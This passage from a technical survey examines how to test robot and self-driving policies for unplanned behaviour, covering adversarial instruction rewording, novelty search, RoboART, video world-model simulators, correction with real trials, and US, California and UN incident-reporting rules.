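Q-DIG filled 97% of the eight styles in one simulator and 91% in another, compared with about 33% for embodied red teaming and 36 to 39% for simple rephrasing. This comparison favors Q-DIG because only Q-DIG targeted those styles. A survey of 40 people provides more independent evidence. They ranked three instructions for each task by how human they sounded, and Q-DIG's average rank was 1.67, against 2.24 for embodied red teaming and 2.10 for rephrasing. But on a seven-point scale, its lead over rephrasing was not significant.

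The failures found in simulation carried over reasonably well to a real robot arm. The arm pushed a Coke can in 9 of 10 trials with the original instruction. With four reworded instructions, it succeeded in 0, 8, 5 and 10 of 10 trials, compared with 4, 7, 4 and 10 in simulation. After training on Q-DIG's other instructions, the robot went from 0 to 7 successes with the worst wording.

The variety didn't always make training more effective. OpenVLA-OFT averaged 82.1% across several sets of instructions after training with Q-DIG, but 87.3% after training with embodied red teaming. In the other simulator, simple rephrasing worked best.

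Srikanth and colleagues also found that rewording instructions is useless as a test on LIBERO tasks where each starting scene went with only one task, because the VLAs solved the task from the images alone. This is an example of what Yang and colleagues call a "vision shortcut". A robot that ignores its instructions will pass every test that only rewords them, so a tester should first check that a different request leads to different behavior.

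### Filling the archive with new behavior

All these methods reward failure, harm or difficulty. Nothing in the idea of an archive requires that. A tester could reward a run for being unlike any earlier run, whether or not the robot succeeded. This is novelty search, and a usual score for a run with descriptor $b$ is its average distance to the $k$ most similar runs in the archive:

$$\text{novelty}(b)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert b-A_i\rVert$$

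where $A_i$ is the $i$-th nearest. A robot that tidied a shelf without being asked would score well the first time and poorly after that.

Researchers have used this to find surprising behavior in swarms of simple robots. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023) combines novelty search with a small number of human judgments about which behaviors look alike, so that the measured distances between behaviors match what people would call different. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) describes a search whose only goal is novelty, followed by a program that groups the results and shows them to the user. *A Development Cycle for Automated Self-Exploration of Robot Behaviors* (2020) proposes finding unanticipated capabilities by exploring without a goal. These projects vary the robot's control program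 to find out what robots could do, whereas a developer with a finished policy has to keep the program fixed and vary the scene.

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, came close to doing this. They kept a trained policy fixed, varied its starting situation and organized the archive by the policy's behavior. One of their two methods was novelty search, which collected unusual runs of every kind. They chose it partly because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a run came to failing. But they were looking for faults, so at the end they filtered the archive for failures, which would have left out any harmless surprises. Their policies were also much simpler than a VLA.

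*BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) takes a similar approach to testing Baidu's Apollo driving system. The program groups short stretches of driving by features such as how the car's motion changes, and it keeps a scene if the car does something new in it, even without breaking a rule. It then uses this collection of legal but unusual driving as a starting point for finding violations. On average, it found 61.8% more violations than the methods it was compared with.

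Archives of behavior can also help an agent recover when it gets stuck. In *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) store planning styles that differ in how much an agent investigates and how directly it pursues its goal, so a stuck agent can switch to another style. This method doesn't test a fixed policy.

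The parts exist, but nobody seems to have combined them for a VLA and published the harmless surprises along with the failures. Doing so would require removing the failure score from Q-DEG and making two other changes. First, the descriptor would have to cover the whole run, for example by recording the order of the robot's actions, because compositional behaviors usually begin partway through. Second, the search would have to limit how strange the motion can be, because the easiest way to produce new motion is to confuse the robot until it flails, and an archive that rewards novelty alone would soon fill with flailing. The working definition suggests accepting a run only if each segment resembles a demonstration, then scoring the novelty of the sequence.

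Each run would also need its own entry, because averaging four runs, as Q-DEG does, blurs a behavior that appears in only one of them. For training data, Q-DEG keeps only the shortest successful run in each scene. A robot that sorts the blocks before finishing takes longer than one that doesn't, so Q-DEG drops the sorting run. Training on the short runs might even make such behavior rarer without anyone having noticed it.

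People would still have to watch the results, because no program can yet reliably classify a new sequence as clever, pointless or dangerous. At a minute each, the 3,200 runs in Q-DEG's budget would take one person about 53 hours to watch. An archive that kept one run from each of 300 kinds of behavior would take five hours.

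## Generated images and video as test worlds

Quality-diversity search and the other methods above can explore only scenes made from what somebody has built in the physics simulator. For example, if nobody has modeled a sponge, these methods can't reveal that a robot would stop packing a lunch box to wipe with one. Every object needs a 3D shape, a texture, a weight and a coefficient of friction, and cloth, liquids and people are especially hard to simulate.

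*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of building a simulation to test a robot arm that picks up toy food. The team used software to turn photographs of about 120 objects into 3D models, then scaled the models to the right size. They also aligned the simulated robot by hand, scanned the room for a background, and adjusted the lighting until the policy did as well as possible.

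Coding agents can now do some of this. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026) describes agents that create objects, arrange factory scenes and program the conveyors. The simulated robot then does one job after another without a reset, so anything it leaves behind stays there for the next job. A towel left on a stove could therefore affect a later job. But the company has so far tested only scripted movements, not learned policies, and it found that automatic checks did not reliably catch the agents' mistakes.

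A developer can also skip the modeling by starting from a real camera image and having an image or video model generate what the robot would see in another scene or after its next movement.

### Predicting failure from edited photographs

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, published a simple version in February 2025. Their system, RoboART, never runs the policy in the changed scene, even in simulation. It estimates how unfamiliar the scene would look to the policy:

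1. A researcher describes a change in words, such as adding a person near the table.
2. An image generator makes four edited versions of a real photograph from the start of a run. A vision-language model picks the best one or discards all four.
3. The program computes the policy embedding of the edited image and measures how far it is from the embeddings of familiar images.
4. After doing this for 100 photographs, the program counts how many are beyond a threshold.

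The distance for an edited image $o$ is

$$s(o)=\min_i\left(1-\frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\lVert\phi(o)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(o_i)\rVert}\right)$$

where $\phi$ is the policy embedding and the $o_i$ are images from the training runs. The fraction is the same similarity measure as in a language search, so the distance is zero if the two embeddings point in the same direction. In the experiments, Majumdar and colleagues averaged over the 5 or 10 nearest images instead of using only the nearest.

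The prediction is then

$$\text{predicted success rate}=1-\frac{\text{number of edited images with } s(o)>\tau}{\text{number of edited images}}$$

The threshold $\tau$ comes from unedited photographs that the policy did not train on. The policies in the experiments succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions, so the researchers set $\tau$ to let about 65% of these photographs pass. With 100 photographs, their formula sets $\tau$ to the 66th smallest distance. If the distances for 90 of 100 edited images exceed $\tau$, the predicted success rate is 10%.

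Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on a real arm. They used two grasping policies and twelve changes, including colored lights, new table backgrounds, a laptop on the table and a person standing close by. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers say 0.19 is roughly the noise to expect from about 20 trials per condition. That estimate seems too high, because random variation in 20 trials would produce an average error of at most about 0.09.

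Changing the height of the table by a few centimeters cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing near the table made little difference. This would have been hard to guess, but RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would matter much more. The researchers then collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where RoboART predicted the worst performance. After further training, the policy's success rate in those conditions was two to seven times as high.

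The method can't detect a change that isn't visible in the image, such as the shifted weight in Agia and colleagues' recycling bin. It also uses only the first image of a run, and the edited views from different cameras may not match.

A more basic problem is that RoboART flags scenes that look unfamiliar, but the parts of a compositional behavior are familiar by definition. It might give a reassuring score to a wet plate next to a cloth, even though that scene could lead the robot from unloading into wiping. It also outputs only a success rate, so there is no behavior to watch.

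### Running a policy inside generated video

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team published *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, which describes a method for generating robot behavior that people can watch. The method uses a world model, a learned model that generates what a policy's sensors would show after each action. The team built it by further training Veo 2, a video generator that had learned from a large collection of videos, on robot recordings.

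The policy takes the current images and outputs the robot's next movements. The video model takes the images and the planned robot poses and generates the frames that should follow. The policy then receives the new frames, and the cycle repeats. This is called a closed loop because the policy's actions affect the images it receives next. The robot has four cameras, one above, one at the side and one on each wrist, and the model generates all four views together.

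To change a scene, the team edits the overhead picture with an image generator. For example, it adds a pink brush to a scene with a banana and changes the instruction so the robot has to move the brush instead. A second version of Veo then fills in the other three views. The team doesn't have to model the brush, but the result depends on what the generators have learned about brushes.

The team validated the system with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks for a two-armed robot. In familiar scenes, it ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. The team then took the best version and made four kinds of change: a new background, a small extra object, a large extra object, and a new object to handle. They built matching real scenes and compared the results using two measures. One was the ordinary correlation between predicted and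 real success rates. The other was a rank-violation score,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\ \lvert R_i-R_j\rvert\, v_{ij}$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate in condition $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts conditions $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose the real rates are 80%, 74% and 40%, and the simulator swaps the first two. Each of those contributes 0.06 and the third contributes nothing, so the score is 0.04. Swapping conditions with very different success rates costs much more.

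Across the four kinds of change, the correlation was 0.86 and the rank-violation score was 0.06. The simulator correctly predicted that extra objects would hurt performance least, a new background more, and a new object to handle most. A correlation across only four kinds of change is weak evidence by itself, because four pairs of unrelated random numbers reach 0.86 or more about 7% of the time. The team's comparisons between policy versions add some support, especially for changes of background and extra objects.

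The videos also showed why the robot failed. When told to put the unfamiliar brush in a bowl, it often went for a more familiar object, such as the banana.

### Two unsafe behaviors that also happened in reality

The team next looked for unsafe behavior. They generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, then used a language model to keep only cases where both the picture and the instruction were needed to see the danger. An instruction to pour bleach on a computer would not qualify, because a filter could reject it without running the policy.

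In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The gripper moved to the block and touched the hand. In another, a pair of scissors lay on an open laptop. When told to close the laptop, the robot closed it on the scissors, which could have broken the screen. When the team set up both scenes with real props, the real robot did the same things.

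Someone defining "close the laptop" in advance would probably have excluded closing it on scissors, so this behavior can count as unplanned. It also shows why generated scenes are useful, since the motion is ordinary and only the scissors make it harmful.

These two cases show that a behavior found in generated video can be real, but not how often, because the team doesn't report how many scenes it tried or how many generated behaviors failed to appear with props. The team also began its search with hazards, so it would have missed harmless behaviors, such as a robot tidying the desk before closing the laptop.

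*StressDream* (2026) makes the search for bad outcomes more systematic, for both cars and robot arms. Video generators of this kind start from random noise, and StressDream adjusts that noise to steer the video toward an outcome that a tester has described in words. A constraint keeps the noise typical of what the generator normally draws, so that the video stays plausible. The method resembles adaptive stress testing and also requires someone to name the failure first. StressDream may also be unable to produce outcomes that were absent from the world model's training data.

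### Right success rate, wrong behavior

Generated video can match a robot's real success rate but show different failures. Suppose a robot fails 30 of 100 real runs because it drops the cup, and 30 of 100 generated runs because it reaches for the plate. The developer would look for the cause of a reaching error that the real robot doesn't make, and would miss the dropped cups. Matching success rates also can't show whether unplanned behavior in the video would occur in reality, because a robot that wipes the counter halfway through and then finishes its task still counts as a success.

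In October 2026, *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues) tested this directly by running the same policies from the same starting scenes in seven world models and in a reference environment, either a physics simulator or a real humanoid robot. Experts labeled each failure by type and by the stage of the task where it happened. A planning failure meant choosing the wrong target or order of steps, and an execution failure meant carrying out the right step badly.

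The table gives results for five policies on 20 simulated tasks. It shows how well differences between the policies in the world model matched those in the reference simulator, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Of the world models, DW05 best tracked success rates. The last column compares the reference simulator with a second run of itself.

| What the researchers compared | DW05 | Simulator run twice |
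|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Frequency of planning failures | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Frequency of execution failures | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Stage at which failures happened | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Even the model that best predicted success rates was therefore almost useless for comparing where different policies fail. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of reference runs and failed to place a block in 16%. DreamDojo, another world model, predicted 6% and 46% for these failures.

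Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes that turn success into failure. Rotating a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced one policy's success rate from 100% to 0% in the reference simulator. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, the models underestimated the size of the change in 95.2% of comparisons. Some underestimation is expected because the researchers deliberately chose pairs with large changes, which leave more room to err on the low side. But the simulator's second run reproduced the changes almost exactly, so most of the error must come from the world models.

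Errors in how often each type of failure occurred were smaller for the real humanoid, at about 9 percentage points for the best models. But there were only two tasks, and doing well on one didn't mean a model would do well on the other. A2World was the best of six models at tracking how policies differed in their types of failure when sweeping up trash, and the worst when collecting clothes. Veo was not tested, so it may do better or worse.

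### Why generated robots succeed too often

World models learn mostly from recordings of successful work. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *MiraBench* that such a model learns to expect success from the look of the scene and gives too little weight to the robot's actions. They altered recorded actions so that the task should fail, for instance by releasing an object early or gripping it too weakly. The generated video often showed the task succeeding anyway, in all kinds of world models. They call this "optimism bias", and they found that how realistic a video looked was a poor guide to whether the model followed the actions.

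The same tendency could hide compositional behavior. If a policy stops unloading plates and reaches for a cloth, a model trained only on uninterrupted unloading may generate the next plate in the gripper instead of the cloth. The policy would then see a plate and carry on unloading. None of these studies tests for this, but it is a natural inference from their explanation.

Adding failures to a world model's training data helps it predict failures. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations, carried out the altered actions, and trained existing world models further on the results. On a real robot arm moving a cup, a model trained further on successes alone gave success-like predictions for 27 of 30 failed runs. Adding the altered runs to the training data reduced this to 10 of 30.

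A model can also avoid optimism by predicting failure every time. On one set of simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues found that the model mistook only 2.5% of failures for successes but labeled 99.4% of successes as failures. On another set, their training cut the first error from 80% to 30% and raised the second from 31% to 38%. A developer therefore needs to check both errors, especially when looking for harmless surprises, because a pessimistic model would make them hard to find among the false failures.

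Some world models underestimate policies' success rates overall, and others overestimate them. Veo's predicted success rates were too low, and *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports that pretrained world models tend to underestimate policies. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested overestimated them. A developer therefore can't correct for the error just by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

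### Longer videos and automatic scoring

Google DeepMind's team lists several weaknesses in its simulator. Small objects and close contact are hard to generate, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. If a robot picked up that object, its behavior would seem surprising, but only because of the video model's error. Each run lasted eight seconds, which is long enough to grasp and place an object but too short to lay down a towel and later light the burner. People also had to score every video.

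Newer systems have made progress on length and scoring. Long runs tend to drift because the model generates each frame from its own earlier frames, so small errors build up. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) shows the robot slowly moving out of position or details disappearing in earlier models, and reports more stable results from its own model. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* evaluates runs of up to 40 seconds.

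In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) reduced drift by training their model on slightly imperfect frames it had generated itself. They ran eight policies in the model for 30 seconds at a time, starting from real images in RoboArena, a benchmark in which different laboratories test policies on the same type of robot. The 4,186 videos took about 100 hours on one advanced graphics processor, or under 90 seconds each. A vision-language model scored each video from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real RoboArena leaderboard.

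The scoring method is meant to separate the policy's mistakes from the video model's. If an object vanishes after the robot has picked it up correctly, the policy still gets credit for the grasp. This is sensible for ranking policies, but a score for task progress won't record that a robot also sorted the blocks. To record such extra behavior, someone would have to ask the scoring model to describe everything the robot did that the task didn't require.

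Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine and a nuclear facility. The scores still correlated with the leaderboard at 0.970, and the researchers suggest that the method could test robots before they go to such places. But the leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms, and nobody ran the policies in a real mine, so the same result would appear if the world model had failed to simulate anything that makes a mine different from an ordinary room.

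Other recent systems report similarly high correlations with real success rates. *ProWorld* (2026), which includes failed interactions in its training data, reports 0.95 for three policies on four tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions, but its model received the whole sequence of actions in advance. So did *DreamTrue* (2026), which cut the average error in success rates from a physics simulator's 12.9 percentage points to 7.1, largely by no longer showing false successes after failed grasps. These two tests measure how well a model depicts the results of given actions, but they can't show how a policy would react to the generated images, which is necessary for finding new behavior.

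All these correlations also depend on which policies the researchers chose. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a policy that reaches new situations or exploits errors in the generated video. A policy that combines its skills in new ways is likely to reach new situations.

A developer could check whether a world model reproduces known surprises by taking real runs that contained one, such as GEN-1.5 lifting the paper off the bowl, and starting the world model from the same first images. If the robot lifts the paper in a third of real runs but in none of 50 generated ones, the world model is missing the behavior. Trying surprises from generated video on a real robot would measure how often the world model shows behavior that the robot doesn't produce. The developer would need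 to report the attempts that failed to reproduce the surprise as well as those that succeeded.

### Correcting simulated results with a few real trials

When the question is only how often something happens, a developer can correct for a simulator's average error. Badithela and colleagues run a large number of simulated trials and repeat a random selection of them on the real robot. Their estimate of the real success rate is

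$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i$$

where $Y_i$ is the real result in scene $i$, $f_i$ is the simulated result in the same scene, $n$ is the number of scenes tried both ways, and $N$ is the number tried only in simulation. The second term is the simulator's average, and the first corrects it.

Suppose the simulated success rate over 760 scenes is 70%. In the 60 scenes that the real robot also tried, the simulated rate is 62%, but the robot succeeds only 50% of the time. Subtracting this 12-point gap from 70% gives an estimated real success rate of 58% over all 760 scenes. The estimate is higher than 50% because the 60 scenes were harder than average in simulation.

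The gain depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. With a correlation of 0.72 between paired real and simulated results, 700 extra simulations narrowed the confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. Overall, the method needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials for the same precision. But in one experiment with π0, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulations didn't help. Without correlation, the differences $Y_i-f_i$ vary at least as much as the real results do, so correcting the simulator takes no fewer real trials than ignoring it.

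Badithela and colleagues used a physics simulator and leave testing the method with video models to future work. The formula doesn't require a particular kind of simulator, and $Y_i$ could record any behavior that an observer can recognize, such as whether the robot sorts the blocks. A developer could therefore use the method to estimate how often a known surprising behavior occurs, but it would work poorly for rare behaviors. If a behavior occurs in one run in 200, there is about a 74% chance that it won't appear in any of 60 real trials, in which case the correction will contain no example of it.

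### Generated worlds for driving

*The Waymo World Model*, a February 2026 post by the driverless taxi company Waymo, announces a system for generating test drives. The system is based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive 3D environments. Because Genie 3 learned from a wide range of videos, the system can depict things that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce both camera images and lidar, the laser distance measurements that its cars also use.

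Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can change how the car drives, for instance to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can rearrange the road, the traffic signals and the other road users. They can also change the weather or time of day by describing the change in words. These controls make it easy to add a closed lane to a recorded drive, but someone still has to think of adding it. The system can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

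The published demonstrations show that the system can generate scenes such as a tornado, an elephant, a truck facing the wrong way and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo gives no figures on whether its driving software behaves the same way in generated scenes as on real roads, and doesn't say in the post whether the simulations have revealed any unknown behavior. Flooding is also the subject of a Waymo recall, so the car's behavior in the flooded scene matters more than the scene's realism.

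NVIDIA has published more evidence for its own driving model in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026). NVIDIA trained OmniDreams on 21,000 hours of driving, and it can generate several minutes of video without obvious visual breakdown. A separate program tracks the car and other traffic, while OmniDreams generates what the cameras would see. To check that the generated frames contain what they should, NVIDIA ran ordinary vehicle and lane detectors on them.

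NVIDIA also tested four driving policies in 501 scenes, for 20 seconds each, and compared the results with those from NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real recordings. Both simulators ranked the policies in the same order by total incidents. There are 24 possible orders, so they would agree by chance about 4% of the time. But three of the four policies were the same model with four, two or one cameras, and it would be surprising if fewer cameras led to better driving.

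Neither the NVIDIA comparison nor the Waymo post includes a test against real roads. NVIDIA argues that NuRec is a good substitute for reality near the recording car's path but says that its images get worse farther away, which is where OmniDreams is supposed to be most useful. A car that swerves around a hazard into a closed lane soon leaves the recorded path, and after that there is no reliable recording to compare the generated images with.

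## What deployed fleets record and what they must report

Deployed cars and robots encounter scenes that no tester modeled or thought to generate, and their sensors record what happens. Developers see only a small part of these recordings because the machines soon overwrite most of them. A trigger is a rule or detector that selects which moments a machine saves or sends for review. Government reporting rules act as a second set of triggers because they determine which events a company must disclose.

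### One event, from the road to the test set

Suppose a driverless taxi comes upon boxes that fell from a truck. It steers smoothly around them into a lane that road workers have closed, drives 80 meters past the cones and returns to its own lane. Nobody is working there that day, and the taxi touches nothing.

During the drive, the taxi's computer keeps the last minute or so of camera images, laser and radar measurements, speed and position in a buffer. To be useful for diagnosis, the buffer must also include the software version, the commands to the steering and brakes, and the internal states behind those commands. The internal states are the detected objects and considered paths in a modular car, or the policy embedding and planned actions in an end-to-end car. When a trigger fires, the computer copies the buffer to permanent storage, adds the next few seconds and uploads the clip.

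In this case, the only trigger is a passenger's complaint ten minutes after the swerve, when a one-minute buffer has already overwritten the recording. To investigate complaints that arrive this late, the company would need to keep longer recordings, perhaps a low-resolution copy of each day's trips.

If the clip does survive, a reviewer has to notice what is wrong with it. Someone who is checking whether the taxi avoided the boxes may file it as a success. If the reviewer spots the cones, engineers can turn the event into a test:

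1. They rebuild the scene in a simulator from the recorded data.
2. They run the same software version and check that it enters the closed lane again.
3. They vary the scene by moving the boxes and cones, adding traffic, or changing the light.
4. They run each new software version on the whole set.

The test means little without the second step, which is easy to skip. If the old version never enters the lane in the simulator, the rebuilt scene lacks whatever caused the swerve, and the new version will pass even if the problem remains. The variations help find the cause. For example, if the taxi enters the lane even without the boxes, it is probably misreading the cones.

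A replay becomes less reliable as soon as the car does something it didn't do in the recording. The other cars follow their recorded paths and may drive through it, unless engineers replace them with simulated drivers that react. The camera images also have to show places the real car never went, where NVIDIA says its reconstructed scenes get worse. For a robot arm, it may be easier to set out the same props in a laboratory, as Google DeepMind's team did with the scissors and the laptop.

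### What a trigger can find

Each common trigger responds to a particular sign of trouble, and the closed-lane swerve shows few of these signs.

| Trigger | Behavior it tends to save | Behavior it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Sudden stops, including stops for nothing | Smooth but wrong maneuvers |
| Contact | Collisions and scrapes | Near misses |
| Human takeover | Anything that alarms a person at the controls | Behavior that looks normal, or happens with nobody at the controls |
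| Request for remote help | Situations that the system recognizes as difficult | Confident mistakes |
| Rider complaint | Uncomfortable or frightening driving | Anything that happens in an empty car |

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies that are testing cars to report any braking that cuts speed by at least 3 m/s, with a deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A car that brakes from 35 miles per hour at a steady 4.9 m/s² stops in about 3.2 seconds and 25 meters without meeting the threshold. When braking does meet it, the company must state what kind of object the system was reacting to, and one possible answer is "no recognized object". Those entries would be a good place to look for unplanned behavior.

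Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the trigger. The expected number of examples that a developer finds each week is

$$N\,r\,q\,v$$

where $N$ is the number of trips, $r$ is the share of trips with the behavior, $q$ is the chance that a trigger saves it, and $v$ is the chance that a reviewer then watches the clip and notices. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 trips a week and the behavior occurs in one trip in 10,000, or ten times a week. If $q$ is 2% and $v$ is 10%, the developer finds one example in about 50 weeks. If $q$ is zero, the developer never finds one, however large the fleet grows.

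One remedy is to save some trips at random. A 1% sample of this fleet's trips would contain the behavior about once every ten weeks. If each trip lasted 15 minutes, watching the 1,000 sampled each week at normal speed would take 250 hours, or about six full-time reviewers. The sample also shows how often the triggers miss known behaviors. Learned novelty detectors could reduce the reviewing time, but they also miss some behaviors.

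Records of useful surprises are especially unlikely to be saved. A robot that sorts blocks before finishing its task, as Generalist's sometimes did, doesn't stop, hit anything or ask for help. A customer might tell the company about the sorting, but only if it annoyed or pleased them enough.

### The federal crash order in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires reports from 106 named companies. Its current rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and run until April 2028. They cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person supervises.

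Companies must report certain crashes if the driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. They have five days if someone died or went to the hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag deployed. For automated driving, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes of automated cars go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the automated car hit something, or if no other vehicle was involved.

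NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated car doesn't have to hit anything, as long as its driving may have contributed to the crash. Suppose the taxi's move into the closed lane makes another driver swerve. The order requires the taxi company to file a report if that driver hits a barrier and damages their own car, but not if they just miss it, even though the taxi did the same thing in both cases.

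The order therefore does not require companies to report strange behavior without a crash. Some commenters on the order in 2026 wanted wider reporting. NHTSA declined to add near misses in its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) because reporting them would increase the burden on companies. The agency already expects about 5,425 reports a year on crashes of automated cars, and each report takes about two hours to prepare. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it can request more detail whenever it investigates.

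A separate law also obliges manufacturers to report safety-related defects, and NHTSA points out that this duty doesn't depend on the crash order. If the taxi company concludes that entering closed lanes is a safety defect in its software, it must report the defect even if no crash has occurred. But the company must first discover the behavior and reach that conclusion.

NHTSA also learns of behavior from consumer complaints and the press. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the agency's head said self-driving car companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles. Crash reports are a poor way to find such a pattern because a car can block a fire engine without touching it. A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in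 Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was developing requirements for how automated cars behave on the road.

### California's wider list

California requires more reporting. Its older rules focused on "disengagements", in which the technology failed or a test driver took over for safety. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules on April 28 that require reports on system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking. These reports became mandatory for test vehicles 120 days after the rules took effect, around the end of August.

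A company must now report each time a test driver takes over because of a "system failure", which the California DMV defines as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. The company must report the takeover even if a simulation predicted that nothing bad would have happened without it. But it is unclear whether the definition covers a driver who grabs the wheel as the car heads smoothly toward the cones. A regulator could argue that it does, because the definition includes "degraded" performance. The company could answer that every sensor and computer worked as built. ISO 21448 covers problems that occur even when the components work as built.

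California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the rules for cars in regular service. Companies must send the state their federal crash reports, along with quarterly figures on miles driven and immobilized vehicles. For each immobilization, they must report how long the car was stopped and whether it was on railroad tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle. They must also report when several of their cars got stuck within 50 meters of each other, which may be a bigger problem than any single stop. After the move from testing to deployment, companies report takeovers only for Level 3 cars, which have a person ready in the driver's seat. They no longer report hard braking, but must submit the previous 12 months of hard-braking reports when they apply to make that move.

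Two other provisions can alert the state to behavior that doesn't cause a crash. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees an automated car apparently break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. An officer at the cones could therefore report the taxi even if no software had flagged it.

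The DMV can also demand information about an incident after a credible report from the public, including one posted on a public website. It can ask the company to identify every incident of the same type and give the software version for each. This may be the rules' strongest tool for finding unplanned behavior, because one passenger's video can lead to a search of the whole fleet's records. But the company can find only incidents that its triggers saved or that left a trace in some other record.

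California requires each self-driving car to have a recorder that preserves at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. The recorder doesn't have to save anything if there is no collision. Even after a collision, 30 seconds may be too short to show how an unusual sequence began.

### The new UN regulation

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment, according to UN News (2026).

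The regulation is not yet in force. The Secretary-General received the text on July 28, and it will count as adopted under the treaty after six months unless countries object (United Nations, 2026). The earliest adoption date is therefore late January 2027.

The guidance for the regulation uses the term "reportable occurrences" and sets thresholds for the "critical" ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. "Occurrence" is broader than "crash", so some strange driving without contact could qualify. The thresholds will determine how much, and a smooth move into an empty closed lane could easily fall below them. They matter more here than they might elsewhere because the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reports than on pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative explained at a meeting that GlobalAutoRegs summarizes.

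| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Must a company report strange behavior without a crash? |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash order | In force | No, though a separate law covers safety defects |
| California, testing | In force | Yes, for hard braking, immobilizations, takeovers after system failures and police notices |
| California, regular service | In force | Yes, for immobilizations, police notices, Level 3 takeovers after system failures, and whatever the DMV requests |
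| UN regulation | Not yet in force | Possibly, depending on the thresholds for occurrences |

### Robots in workplaces and homes

These rules apply to road vehicles, so they don't cover robots in warehouses or kitchens. A robot maker can still record a great deal, though the useful triggers for saving a recording would be somewhat different, such as an unexpected force on the arm, an emergency stop, a dropped object, or a task that takes too long. At least one maker keeps recordings of its policies at work, since Physical Intelligence trains π0.7 partly on runs of its earlier models.

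US employers must notify OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, within eight hours of a worker's death and within 24 hours of a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. These reports come from the employer, who may know little about the robot's software. The rules don't require a report when a robot does something unplanned but injures nobody, such as putting a heavy box on a high shelf where nobody asked for it.

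No employer files reports on household robots, but their manufacturers must promptly tell the US Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Car makers have a similar duty, and in both cases reporting depends on the company recognizing the behavior as a defect.

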